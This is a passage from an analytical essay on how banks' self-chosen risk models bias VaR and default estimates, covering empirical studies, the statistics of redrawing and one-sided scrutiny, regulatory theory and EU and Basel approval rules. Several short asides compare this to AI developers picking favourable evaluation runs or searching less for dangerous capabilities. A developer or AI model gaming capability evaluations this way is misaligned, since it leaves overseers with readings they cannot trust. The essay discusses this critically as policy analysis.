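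The main alternative explanation is that some banks underestimated their risk by mistake because their models worked poorly in the crisis. A bank with a lot of mortgage securities in 2007 would have lost money, which reduced its equity, while its model, which relied on data from quiet years, kept underestimating the next loss. Low equity would then be associated with many exceptions even if every bank was honest. Begley and colleagues still found the result after controlling for exposure to mortgage securities and for earlier exceptions, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

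In the quarter after Lehman's collapse, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more in other quarters. Capital was hardest to raise then, but models were also failing badly, so the timing does not show which explains the difference.

Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules to try to separate the two explanations. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters could have one more and still expect to avoid scrutiny. A bank with four to eight could expect scrutiny anyway, so it had less reason to keep its VaR high. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the second 2.38. When the comparison was limited to banks with two to seven past exceptions, whose models should have been more similar, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

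The idea is clever, but the second group contained only 24 observations. Banks in that group still had some reason to be careful, because the capital multiple kept rising until the tenth exception. Exceptions also come in clusters, so a bank that has just had several is probably still in a turbulent market. The study provides good evidence that VaR was least reliable at the banks with the least capital, but weaker evidence that those banks intended this. The unreliability is worrying for a supervisor who relies on VaR, whether or not it was intended.

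A 2013 change in US rules provides another test, because it was meant to make banks capture more of their trading risk. Sizova found that after the change, the six US banks in her sample reported about 35% less risk than the others and had about 1.5 times as many exceptions. However, the US banks with the largest trading businesses reported lower risk and had fewer exceptions, as they would if they had really reduced their risk. With only six US banks, it is hard to tell whether they understated their risk or reduced it.

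### The same borrower, with and without a capital charge

Evidence from bank loans is stronger because two banks often lend to the same company. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied Germany, which in 2007 began letting banks use their own models to set capital for loans. The most important estimate was the probability of default, the chance that a borrower would fail to meet its debts within a year.

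Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had two kinds of loans. For loans in approved portfolios, the bank had to hold more capital when it reported a higher probability of default. For the rest, it still reported the probability but held capital at a fixed rate regardless. The sample covers 2008 to 2012 and includes 45 banks that used their own models.

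All banks that lend to a company should estimate roughly the same probability of default, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year and found that those used to determine capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not. For a typical loan with a reported probability of 0.38%, correcting the gap would raise the required capital from 5.2% of the unsecured amount to about 6%.

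This is close to an experiment on what happens when a reading becomes costly, and it supports Karnofsky's argument about Anthropic's old policy.

The estimates were also too low for loans under the banks' own models. The average estimate for these loans was 1.8%, while the actual default rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6% and the actual rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. The table divides the loans under the banks' own models into four equal groups.

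| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported rate | Capital per €100, from actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks underestimated default rates most for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Honest mistakes would produce part of this pattern, because if estimates are noisy, the group with the lowest ones will contain many accidental underestimates. But the group with the highest estimates should then contain many overestimates, and banks slightly underestimated default rates in that group too, on average. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured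 part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The order in which supervisors approved portfolios is a possible problem, because the approved models may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to capital. Banks had to start with portfolios for which they had good data, and the approved models were slightly better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. Behn and colleagues argue that this should have made the estimates more accurate. The argument is only partly reassuring, since a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default.

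Banks may also have wanted early approval for models that happened to be optimistic. They would then have lowered their capital requirements by choosing which model to use first, without anyone altering an estimate.

Banks charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year, although they reported lower probabilities of default. This is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because the people setting prices seem to have known about risks that were missing from the capital calculation. However, Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

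### Several banks' estimates for one loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that banks in the United States made for loans they shared. Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the money, and US supervisors collect every large member's risk estimates. The data covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013.

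Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate of a loan's probability of default with the median estimate for the same loan. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with a lot could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets (RWA) for a typical loan by a third.

The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in caution between banks as the explanation. Risk estimates from banks with little capital were also worse predictors of the interest rates on their loans. A bank that sincerely thought a borrower was safe should have charged it a lower rate. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reached the same conclusions.

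This comparison measures how much the banks' estimates differ. On average, only 2.4 banks reported estimates for each loan, and with two banks the median is just the midpoint. If one reports 1% and the other 2%, the data do not show which is right. Some of the banks were still in a parallel run, so their estimates did not yet affect their capital, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

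Supervisors can get a cleaner comparison by asking banks to run their models on the same hypothetical portfolio. Plosser and Santos cite one such exercise, run in 2012 by Britain's Financial Services Authority, in which banks' estimates differed for the probability of default and the expected loss after a default. For trading risk, Begley and colleagues cite a 2013 Basel Committee analysis of how much VaR depends on choices such as the simulation method, the length of the data and the assumed correlations.

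A test portfolio resembles a parallel run, with different banks' models applied to the same positions. A wide spread in their risk estimates does not show bias, because honest experts disagree about rare events. Banks also know that the supervisor is watching, so they may be more careful than usual. The syndicate data give reason to suspect bias because the low estimates came from the banks that needed them most.

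In both countries the bias was smaller where outsiders had more information. Plosser and Santos found it mainly in loans to privately held companies, about which less is public. Behn and colleagues found a weaker effect for German borrowers that had an outside agency's credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so the German result is tentative. Still, it suggests that an independent estimate of the same risk can restrain a bank even if the bank keeps its own model.

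The distance between a bank and its supervisor may matter too. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the field by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), concluded that banks have less room to use their discretion when supervisors are further removed from them. They favour simpler rules, such as a limit on total borrowing that ignores risk estimates. Simple rules are harder to manipulate, but they treat safe and dangerous loans alike, the problem internal models were meant to solve.

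### How banks get lower readings

A bank can get a lower risk estimate without changing its model. In Germany, the underestimation of risk came largely from new loans. By 2010, default estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were about one percentage point further below the actual default rate than estimates for loans made in the year before. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules.

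Behn and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in "soft" information, such as an opinion of a company's management. Banks could not alter an approved model without permission, but their staff could leave out unfavourable opinions when entering data. A supervisor who checked every model change would miss these omissions, because the model itself would stay the same.

Trading models offer more visible choices. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, recorded three of them at 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

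- **Simulation method.** A bank can use historical simulation or generate random market movements, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo went with readings about 10% higher.
- **Holding period.** Capital rules required a ten-day VaR. Banks could model ten days directly or multiply a one-day figure by √10, about 3.16. Multiplying went with readings about 13% higher.
- **Length of data.** Banks had to use at least one year of market data. Using more went with readings about 50% higher, so a bank that kept to the minimum reported about a third less risk.

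A bank could defend any of these choices. Historical simulation is simpler and easier to explain, for example, and recent data may describe today's markets better. But banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice.

Banks with simpler or safer portfolios might also prefer simpler methods, in which case their lower readings would be correct. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a newer version of the study, reports evidence against this explanation. Banks that used the softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

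Outside turbulent periods, the softer choices did not lead to frequent exceptions or penalties, partly because banks generally overstated VaR. If a bank's VaR is 28% too high and the bank cuts it by a fifth, the result is still about 2% too high (1.28 × 0.8 ≈ 1.02). The bank can hold less capital and still pass its backtest, and the problem appears only when markets become turbulent.

Mariathasan and colleagues also cite earlier work on credit risk, which found that banks reported less risk once supervisors had approved their models, especially if they had little capital. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because regulators set requirements slightly lower under the new approach to reward banks for the cost of adopting it. The difference between banks with more and less capital is better evidence, since the reward was meant for both.

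### Why VaR was too high and default estimates too low

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a bank can overstate its VaR in most years and still overstate it less, or understate it, when it is short of capital. Most of these studies are about how VaR estimates respond to incentives rather than their average level.

The errors also had different consequences. A VaR that is too low can produce an exception the next day, and the penalty follows a published scale. An estimate that one company in a thousand will default takes years to check, and Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a poor credit model. So it makes sense that banks were cautious about VaR in calm years and optimistic about defaults. The consequences of errors in AI evaluations are more like those for default estimates.

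### Model changes after exceptions

Sizova's study comes closest to a full list of model changes, including those that never led to a scandal. She found 252 changes between 2002 and 2019 in the public reports of 17 banks. Of these, 146 (58%) lowered the capital requirement. The others raised it or could not be classified. Among the banks that published amounts from late 2013, the average reduction was over $125 million a quarter and the average increase was just over $50 million.

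These figures look suspicious but do not establish bias, because if VaR was too high in most years, honest corrections would usually have lowered it. Changes made after a run of exceptions are more revealing, because an honest correction should then raise VaR.

Sizova estimated that each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to change its model and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. The choice of model also affects the number of exceptions, which could bias a simple comparison, so she used only the variation in exceptions that she could predict from market volatility combined with the legal powers of each country's supervisor.

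This method works only if a supervisor's powers affect model changes through exceptions alone. That is doubtful, since a powerful supervisor could demand or discourage a change directly. Sizova's data also show that banks adopted stricter models more often in 2007 and 2008, when exceptions were most common. The finding that banks left failing models in place is therefore uncertain.

On average, model changes were associated with about 30% fewer exceptions, which suggests that many were real improvements. But when a bank already faced a higher capital requirement because of past exceptions, a model change was associated with about four times as many exceptions. This is the closest these studies come to evidence on model changes under pressure. These banks may have chosen poor models, or they may have changed models while their own markets were unusually turbulent.

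Banks have also made other reported figures look better when a test was due. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2020), cited by Mariathasan and colleagues, found that European banks lowered their projected loan losses between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests by changing their models. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, examines a 2011 European Banking Authority exercise that put pressure on banks' capital ratios. Banks raised their reported capital by changing the adjustments in the calculation, without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. This happened much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that some national supervisors allowed it. The banks changed how they measured capital rather than their risk models, but the effect on the ratio was similar.

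There is little direct evidence on model changes during a limit breach. Sizova's data do not show whether a bank was over one of its own limits when it changed its model, and banks rarely publish that information. To find out how often a model change ends a breach, researchers would need the dates of the changes and breaches, and the risk figures from the old and new models for the same positions. Supervisors can collect these more easily, as JPMorgan's reports to the OCC showed.

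## Theory of letting the measured party choose the model

The statistical studies found lower risk estimates where high ones were expensive, but they could rarely show that anyone meant to mislead. Simple probability suggests that estimates can be too low without any such intent. Even if every available model is unbiased, an organisation's estimates will be too low on average if it looks for a new model only when the old one's estimate is higher than it would like.

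### Redrawing an unwelcome reading

Suppose a desk's true risk is 110 and its limit is 100. Each available model is equally likely to overstate or understate the risk by 20, so it is unbiased. Any one model will give a reading of either 130 or 90, and so has a 50% chance of showing that the desk is over its limit.

Now suppose that the desk responds to every limit breach by switching to a fresh model with an independent error. It stays in breach only if both models overstate the risk, which has a probability of

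1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The average final reading falls from 110 to 100. An outsider who examined either model would find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from the rule for switching.

Switching does reduce false alarms. If the desk's true risk were 90, the chance of a false alarm would be a half with a single model and a quarter with switching. But the desk can reduce false alarms just as much by averaging the old and new readings. The table gives the chance that the desk ends up in breach under different rules.

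| Rule | True risk 110 (over the limit) | True risk 90 (within it) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 50% | 50% |
| After a breach, switch to a new model | 25% | 25% |
| After a breach, average the old and new readings | 50% | 25% |
| Always average two models | 75% | 25% |

A second model is therefore useful during a breach, as long as the desk keeps the first model's reading, which it can do by running both models in parallel.

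### Choosing the lowest of several estimates

A team can also try several models before it adopts one. If it always picks the model with the lowest reading, that reading will be too low on average, and the shortfall grows with the number of models tried. The table assumes a true risk of 110 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20.

| Models tried | Average error of the lowest, in standard deviations | Average reading |
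|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | −0.56 | 98.7 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 93.1 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 86.7 |

Trying two models is enough to bring the average reading below the limit of 100.

Real models share data and assumptions, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the shortfall is half as large, and the lowest of five readings averages 98.4. The team can also get five readings from one model by varying the length of the data or the simulation method.

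An AI developer faces the same temptation when it can run an evaluation in several ways and report the lowest score. Reporting the highest score would bias the result upwards, but may be better because evaluations tend to underestimate what a model can do.

### When it is right to doubt a breach

People who question a reading during a breach often have a sound statistical reason for doing so. A noisy reading that crosses a limit is more likely than a typical reading to be an overestimate, because an upward error can push a reading over the limit.

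Suppose that a desk's true risk varies around an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and that the model's error has the same standard deviation. Both are normally distributed. Half of the variation in the readings is then real and half is error, so the best estimate of the true risk lies halfway between the average and the reading:

best estimate = 80 + ½ × (reading − 80)

A reading of 110 breaches the limit of 100, but the best estimate of the true risk is 95, and there is about a 36% chance that the true risk is over 100. A risk manager who said the reading was probably too high would be right, and might be right to say so after most breaches.

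But the same formula turns a reading of 50 into a best estimate of 65, so the reason for doubting the 110 applies equally to the 50. If the desk adjusts only the readings that breach its limit, its average reading will fall to about 76, although its average true risk is still 80.

The argument also assumes that the desk is carrying its usual positions. If it has just added enough new positions to raise its expected risk from 80 to 120, the best estimate after a reading of 110 is 115, so the reading is probably too low. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was in this situation in January 2012, when new trades had pushed its VaR over the limit.

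### One-sided scrutiny and fixed reviews

Uneven checking creates a bias even when every correction is right. Suppose that a bank's models contain twenty errors, of which ten raise a reading by 5 and ten lower one by 5. Because staff look harder at high readings, they find eight of the errors that raise readings and two of those that lower them. The errors that remain add up to

2 × 5 − 8 × 5 = −30

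The errors cancelled out before the review. An auditor who checked the ten corrections would approve them all and would discover the bias only by looking for errors the staff had missed.

The bank can remove this bias by reviewing its models on dates set in advance and applying the same checks whatever the readings are. In the redraw example, a desk that switches models on a fixed date will still detect that it is over the limit half the time, and its average reading will stay at 110, though individual readings will still be noisy. This works only if the bank decides beforehand how it will choose the new model, since a team that tries five candidates at its annual review and adopts the one with the lowest reading will bring the bias back.

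A bank that finds a serious error the day after a review shouldn't have to wait a year to fix it, as a strict schedule would require. The schedule could allow urgent corrections on the condition that somebody also searches for errors in the other direction, and that the old reading continues to count against the limit until the search is complete. At JPMorgan, such a search might have found the formula that halved market movements.

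### Penalties for exceptions, and letting the bank name its own figure

Economists have mostly studied the case of a bank that knows its risk and would like to report less of it. Their models are about regulatory capital requirements, not a bank's own limits, but the incentive is similar.

In *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, Lucas (2001) asked whether penalties for backtesting exceptions give banks a reason to use the correct model. He assumed that holding capital is costly for a bank and that too many exceptions raise its capital requirement. He found that banks would tend to underreport their risk and that only much stricter penalties would stop them. An earlier version, *Testing backtesting* (Lucas, 1998), reached a similar conclusion for different planning horizons and for portfolios with more frequent extreme losses.

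The old Basel rules set capital at three to four times VaR, with higher multiples for banks that had too many exceptions. By a rough calculation, a bank with a true VaR of $100 million would need $300 million of capital if it reported honestly. If it reported $50 million, it would have about 30 exceptions a year and face the maximum multiple, but it would need only 4 × $50 million = $200 million. The higher multiple therefore cannot deter a bank from understating its VaR by more than a quarter, and only the threat of losing permission to use the model can.

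Lucas's prediction doesn't fit the calm years in which banks overstated their VaR. Banks may fear a supervisor's attention more than Lucas's model allows. Sizova's model includes such caution by letting banks differ in how much they dislike risk. The more a bank dislikes risk, the smaller the penalty needed to keep it honest. She concludes from her data that actual penalties would be adequate only if banks were more cautious than they are.

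The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a bolder idea, a "pre-commitment" approach in which regulators would stop approving models. Each bank would state the most it expected to lose on trading over a period such as the next quarter, and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty.

Let C be the bank's commitment, k the cost of holding a dollar of capital for the quarter, and p the fine for each dollar of loss beyond C. Raising C by a dollar costs the bank k, and saves it p if the loss L turns out to be larger than C. The bank will therefore raise C until

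P(L > C) = k / p

If capital costs 2 cents per dollar and the regulator wants a 1% chance that losses exceed capital, the fine must be $2 per dollar of excess loss. The bank could then use any model and change it at any time, because understating its risk would add more to its expected fines than it saved in capital costs.

The Federal Reserve Board thought pre-commitment might work better than checking models, because nobody can estimate extreme losses precisely and a backtest can easily miss a serious underestimate. The size of a loss also depends on how quickly managers cut their positions, which VaR does not capture. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, analysed how the scheme would interact with deposit insurance that costs a bank the same however much risk it takes. Ten banking organisations tried the scheme (Considine 1998, *Pilot Exercise*), but supervisors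 continued to approve models.

The Board identified the scheme's main weakness, which is that a bank close to insolvency has little reason to fear a fine it will never be able to pay. It therefore asked whether to restrict the scheme to banks with enough capital. It also wanted the power to suspend penalties after extreme market movements, and asked whether banks would then take the threat of penalties less seriously.

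Even at a healthy bank, the managers would choose the risk while the shareholders paid the fine. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, argue that shareholders can solve this with suitable pay contracts if managers care only about money. If managers also want to be stars, tighter control reduces profit, so shareholders will leave some room for very large bets. A fixed rule that ties positions to capital avoids the problem but also prevents some sensible trades.

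Daripa and Varotto suggest combining the two approaches. A bank would name its own figure, but if its losses exceeded that figure, it would have to follow a fixed rule for a set number of periods. Managers who enjoy taking risks would have something to lose, provided they expected to stay in their jobs. Australia's regulator did something similar when it made National Australia Bank use the standard method until the bank had repaired its controls.

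### When the losses come too late

Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2015) offers the most complete comparison of remedies. In his model, a bank knows which of several risk models is correct and chooses one to report. Reporting a more optimistic one lets the bank borrow and lend more. The regulator sees only the report and, later, how many borrowers default.

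Penalties work well if the models make clearly different predictions. Suppose a safe bank has low losses 90% of the time and a risky bank 60% of the time, and either could earn $9 million by using a standard rule instead of its own model. The regulator lets a bank that reports the safe model keep $10 million if its losses are low and nothing if they are high. A bank that reports the risky model keeps $9 million whatever its losses.

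The safe bank can expect 0.9 × 10 = $9 million. A risky bank that pretends to be safe can expect only 0.6 × 10 = $6 million, so it does better by telling the truth. But if the risky bank had low losses 89% of the time and could earn only $8 million under the standard rule, it could expect $8.9 million from pretending, and it would lie unless it faced some other penalty for doing so.

The scheme also fails if the models differ only in their predictions of extreme losses. A bank that reports the optimistic model can operate with little capital, so it may go bankrupt before its losses are large enough to show which model was right. Colliard points out that a bankrupt bank is hard to penalize.

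His answer is to rescue failed banks that had warned of high risk and let the shareholders of other failed banks lose everything. This gives a bank a reason to report bad news, but it commits the public to bailing out shareholders. If the regulator rules out bailouts, it can require so much capital that any bank would survive long enough to pay a penalty, or it can let banks that report high risk keep extra profit.

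If the regulator cannot use penalties, it can make required capital depend less on reported risk. Suppose the ideal requirement is 4% for a safe bank and 8% for a risky one, and that getting a false model approved costs a bank as much as holding 3 percentage points more capital. The risky bank would come out 1 percentage point ahead by lying. With requirements of 4.5% and 7.5% it would gain nothing, although the safe bank would hold slightly too much capital and the risky one slightly too little.

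Colliard ranks all these options above a floor, a minimum amount of capital that applies whatever risk the bank's model estimates. A floor makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates. Higher rates make lending more profitable for riskier banks that are still above the floor, giving them more reason to adopt optimistic models that let them lend more.

This warning is useful but depends on the bank knowing the correct model. Colliard accepts that a floor may help if banks are honestly mistaken. In the redraw example, nobody knows which model is right, and a floor would at least limit how far a lucky draw could reduce the requirement. A regulator can seldom tell whether an estimate is dishonest or merely selected, so the case against floors is weaker than the ranking suggests.

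The later journal version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019), puts more weight on audits. Making capital requirements less sensitive to the model also makes audits cheaper, because banks have less to gain by cheating. But a national supervisor may want lower requirements than international rules prescribe, and tolerating biased models may serve its own goals best. A country therefore can't assume that another country's supervisor wants accurate risk estimates.

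### Why a regulator might choose not to look

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) show in *Regulating a Model* that audits can make a bank learn less about its own risk, even if they cost nothing. In their setup, the bank does not know its risk at first. It decides how detailed a model to build, and it can build several and show the regulator only some.

In their example, a bank that owes $1 can invest $1 in a project that returns $2 or nothing. Four situations are equally likely. The regulator wants the bank to invest only if the project is worth more than it costs. The shareholders also gain from some projects that are worth less than they cost, because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss.

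| Situation | Chance of success | Project's net value ($) | Shareholders' gain ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| B | 40% | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| C | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| D | 80% | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a coarse one that only distinguishes A from the rest. If the regulator sees everything, a bank with the detailed model can invest only in D, and its shareholders gain an average of 0.60 / 4 = $0.15. With the coarse model, the regulator allows the project in B, C and D, because on average it is worth slightly more than it costs. The shareholders then gain an average of (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60) / 4 = $0.185, so the bank builds only the coarse model.

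If the regulator promises not to look further, the bank builds both models and shows the regulator only the coarse one. It uses the detailed model privately to avoid C, where its shareholders would lose money. The average net value of its investments rises from $0.05 to $0.10. The regulator would prefer to see the detailed model, which would raise the average to $0.15, but the bank would not build that model if it had to show it.

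The result changes if the bank owes only $0.80. Its shareholders then have more of their own money at stake, so they want the detailed model even if the regulator will see it, and full monitoring is best. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is also best for banks that gain very little from information, because the regulator could encourage them to gather it only by looking so seldom that it would learn almost nothing. The case for monitoring less applies to banks between these two extremes. Penalties for knowingly making a bad investment can also discourage banks from gathering information, since a bank can avoid the penalties by not finding out whether the investment is bad.

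A contributor to a 1990s *Panel Discussion* on bank regulation suggested that banks might build one set of models for themselves and another for their regulators. The contributor added that fixed risk weights might distort banks' incentives just as badly.

The argument for looking less assumes that the regulator can keep its promise, which would be difficult after a large loss. It also assumes that the regulator can neither build a model itself nor order the bank to build a particular one. An AI developer that has to disclose every dangerous ability it finds might likewise search less thoroughly, but an outside evaluator with access to the AI model could run the tests the developer skipped. The risk that dangerous abilities go undetected is greatest when only the developer can test for them.

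### Rare and unobservable losses

The theories give conflicting advice partly because they make different assumptions about what the regulator can observe and promise.

| Source | Advice | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Much stricter penalties for exceptions | Losses too rare to produce exceptions |
| Kupiec and O'Brien | Let the bank name its maximum loss and penalise any excess | Banks near insolvency; managers who don't bear the penalty |
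| Colliard | Penalties where losses reveal the right model; otherwise less sensitive capital requirements | The bank fails before the losses reveal anything |
| Leitner and Yilmaz | Monitor some banks fully and others less | The regulator cannot promise not to look |

Penalties become impractical as losses become rarer. In Sizova's model, a bank that is indifferent to risk reports honestly only if the expected penalty for understating its risk is at least as large as the capital saving. If understating its risk is worth $1 million to the bank and a loss exposes the understatement 20% of the time, a penalty of $5 million is enough. If the chance is 1%, the penalty must be $100 million, and at 0.1% it must be $1 billion. A loss that rare may also be so large that the bank can't pay the penalty.

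For most AI capability thresholds, even an enormous penalty for wrongly declaring a model safe would have nothing to trigger it, because the developer may never learn of the mistake. An auditor can repeat the developer's evaluation but cannot compare the result with a true level of risk. The rules that still work don't depend on the outcome. They include fixing the tests and review dates in advance, keeping the old readings, and reporting every test the developer ran. These rules would not make a poor test accurate, but they would stop the developer from choosing among tests by their results.

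## Bank rules on approving and testing internal models

Bank regulators already require some of what the theory recommends. A bank that wants to change the internal model behind its capital requirement must have the change checked and compare the new readings with the old ones. If the difference is large, the bank must keep using the old reading until its supervisor approves the change.

### From proposal to permission

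The bank must first check the change itself. The Basel Committee requires a unit separate from the model's designers to validate each capital model at least once a year and after every significant change. The unit must also test whether the model's assumptions underestimate risk. European supervisors make further checks under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1085* (2024). Outside firms that helped develop a model may not help validate it, and the bank must keep records that a qualified outsider could follow, including a history of amendments.

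The bank then measures how much the change alters the model's results. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025), which covers the newest market-risk models, requires the bank to calculate those results with and without the change on 15 consecutive business days. The largest effect during that period determines what the bank must do.

| Effect of the change | On the total from internal models | On any one main component | What the bank must do |
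|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 10% or more | 15% or more | Get permission first |
| Moderate fall | 5% to 10% | 10% to 15% | Give four weeks' notice, with the validators' report |
| Large rise | 15% or more | 20% or more | Get permission first |
| Moderate rise | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | Give four weeks' notice, with the validators' report |
| Anything smaller | – | – | Give four weeks' notice, with basic information |

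The thresholds are lower for falls in the capital requirement than for rises, so a bank needs permission for smaller changes when they save it capital. For older VaR models, however, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) requires permission for a rise or fall of 5% in the total market-risk requirement or 10% in one of the main risk figures. For credit models, the same regulation counts only falls. Stricter treatment of falls makes sense because banks gain from them, but the thresholds apply only when a bank proposes a change, so they don't address a bank that keeps using an optimistic model.

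Some changes need permission whatever their size, such as a switch between historical simulation and Monte Carlo simulation. Supervisors must also treat related changes as one. For example, three successive related changes that each cut the total by 4% would each need only basic notice, but together they cut it by 11.5% (1 − 0.96³) and need permission.

Banks can still get around the thresholds. The thresholds apply to the whole bank, so a large change on one desk can fall below them. If a desk contributes €8 million to a total of €100 million and a new model halves its share, the total falls by only 4%. The bank also chooses the 15 days from any part of the previous nine months. It must justify them as representative, and its validators must verify this, but the choice could still matter a good deal, since the ratio between the old and new readings at JPMorgan grew from 2.0 to 2.8 in ten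 weeks.

Banks don't have to report corrections of errors within the methods that the supervisor has approved. This is practical because supervisors could hardly review every mistyped price. But if staff look harder for errors that raise measured risk than for errors that lower it, their corrections can gradually bias the measure downward without the bank having to notify the supervisor.

One provision comes close to a rule about changes that end a breach. It applies when a desk has had too many backtesting exceptions to keep using its internal model, and the bank changes how it calculates profit and loss in a way that removes enough exceptions for the desk to keep using it. The bank must then give notice with full documentation, whatever the effect on its capital, but the provision doesn't require permission.

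Once a supervisor has approved a large change, the new model takes effect on the date stated in the permission. JPMorgan used its new model to calculate its risk figures for 27 January 2012, three days before its validation group formally approved it.

The 15-day comparison is a short parallel run. For a bank's first approval, the Basel Committee requires a report on a full year of test results, and supervisors may also insist on a period of live testing. A year of results is much better for judging accuracy, but a bank with a faulty model would have to keep using it for another year while the replacement was tested. For a small change, a short comparison followed by close monitoring is a reasonable compromise. For a change that halves the reading, a 15-day comparison shows how far apart the two models are but gives little evidence of which one is right.

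### The model that JPMorgan did not submit

JPMorgan used one set of VaR models, at 99% confidence, to calculate capital and another, at 95%, for its internal limits and its reports to investors. US rules required approval only for models used to calculate capital, and the bank did not classify its January 2012 model as a capital model.

Senator Carl Levin, who had chaired the Senate investigation, described the response of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in a May 2013 letter to the Federal Reserve and two other regulators. The letter, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012), is misdated, since it discusses a March 2013 hearing. The OCC did not notice the new model at the time. It later decided that the bank should have sought approval, because the model had nonstandard features and understated risk. The OCC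 also raised the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA).

The boundary was therefore less clear than the bank had assumed. But a duty to seek approval is hard to apply if it depends on whether the model understates risk, because the approval process is meant to test that.

The Senate subcommittee's report recommended that regulators require banks to disclose any risk or capital model that materially lowers measured risk or required capital, and that regulators investigate it. Because this test depends on a model's effect, it would have covered the January model whatever the bank used it for. The workload for regulators looks manageable, at least for capital models. Over 18 years, the 17 banks in Sizova's study publicly reported 146 changes that lowered their capital requirements, or about eight a year in total. Changes to internal limit models are probably more common, so supervisors would need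 a threshold like the European ones.

In his letter, Levin went further. He asked regulators to consider requiring standardised models, and to bar unconventional techniques until a bank had shown that they were at least as accurate and reliable as the model they replaced. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) would then have had to prove this for its new model, and it didn't have the data to do so. But a standard model can be wrong for every bank at once, and a bank that finds a better method may struggle to prove that it is better.

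Levin also questioned why banks should have different VaR models for regulators, investors and their own managers, and found no public policy reason for it. One reason is that a second model can expose problems in the first. JPMorgan's comprehensive risk measure gave a useful warning in March 2012 because it came from a different model run by other people. The danger is that a bank can change one model without telling anyone who relies on the other. Requiring banks to report such changes, with both readings, would deal with most of that danger and still let them use several models.

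International rules have since narrowed the gap. The Basel Committee now expects a bank's capital model and internal risk model to cover the same risk factors. In the EU, a bank must give notice of significant changes to how it sets limits. But the numerical thresholds are based on the effect on capital, so a bank might still lower the risk figure it compares with a desk's limit without permission.

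Approval also has little effect unless someone checks which models are in use. The OCC found that JPMorgan was running 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected. In another case, the CIO had used a capital model for several years without internal approval because its developers had never supplied the documents the reviewers requested. The reviewers were formally independent, but they had not told senior management, and the business could ignore them.

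### What backtesting can detect

After approval, backtesting is the main check on a model. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced the zones that supervisors use. A 99% VaR should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and faces no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model.

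The penalty is a higher multiplier on the model's capital figure. Under the current standard, the multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.76 at six, 1.83 at seven, 1.88 at eight, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 at ten. The old multipliers ranged from 3 to 4, so the maximum increase is still one third.

Suppose that a model has exceptions on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate. If the days are independent, the chance that it stays in the green zone is the sum of the chances of having zero, one, two, three or four exceptions:

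P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

= 0.6% + 3.3% + 8.3% + 14.0% + 17.7% = 43.9%

The table gives the chances for other models, using the Basel Committee's figures.

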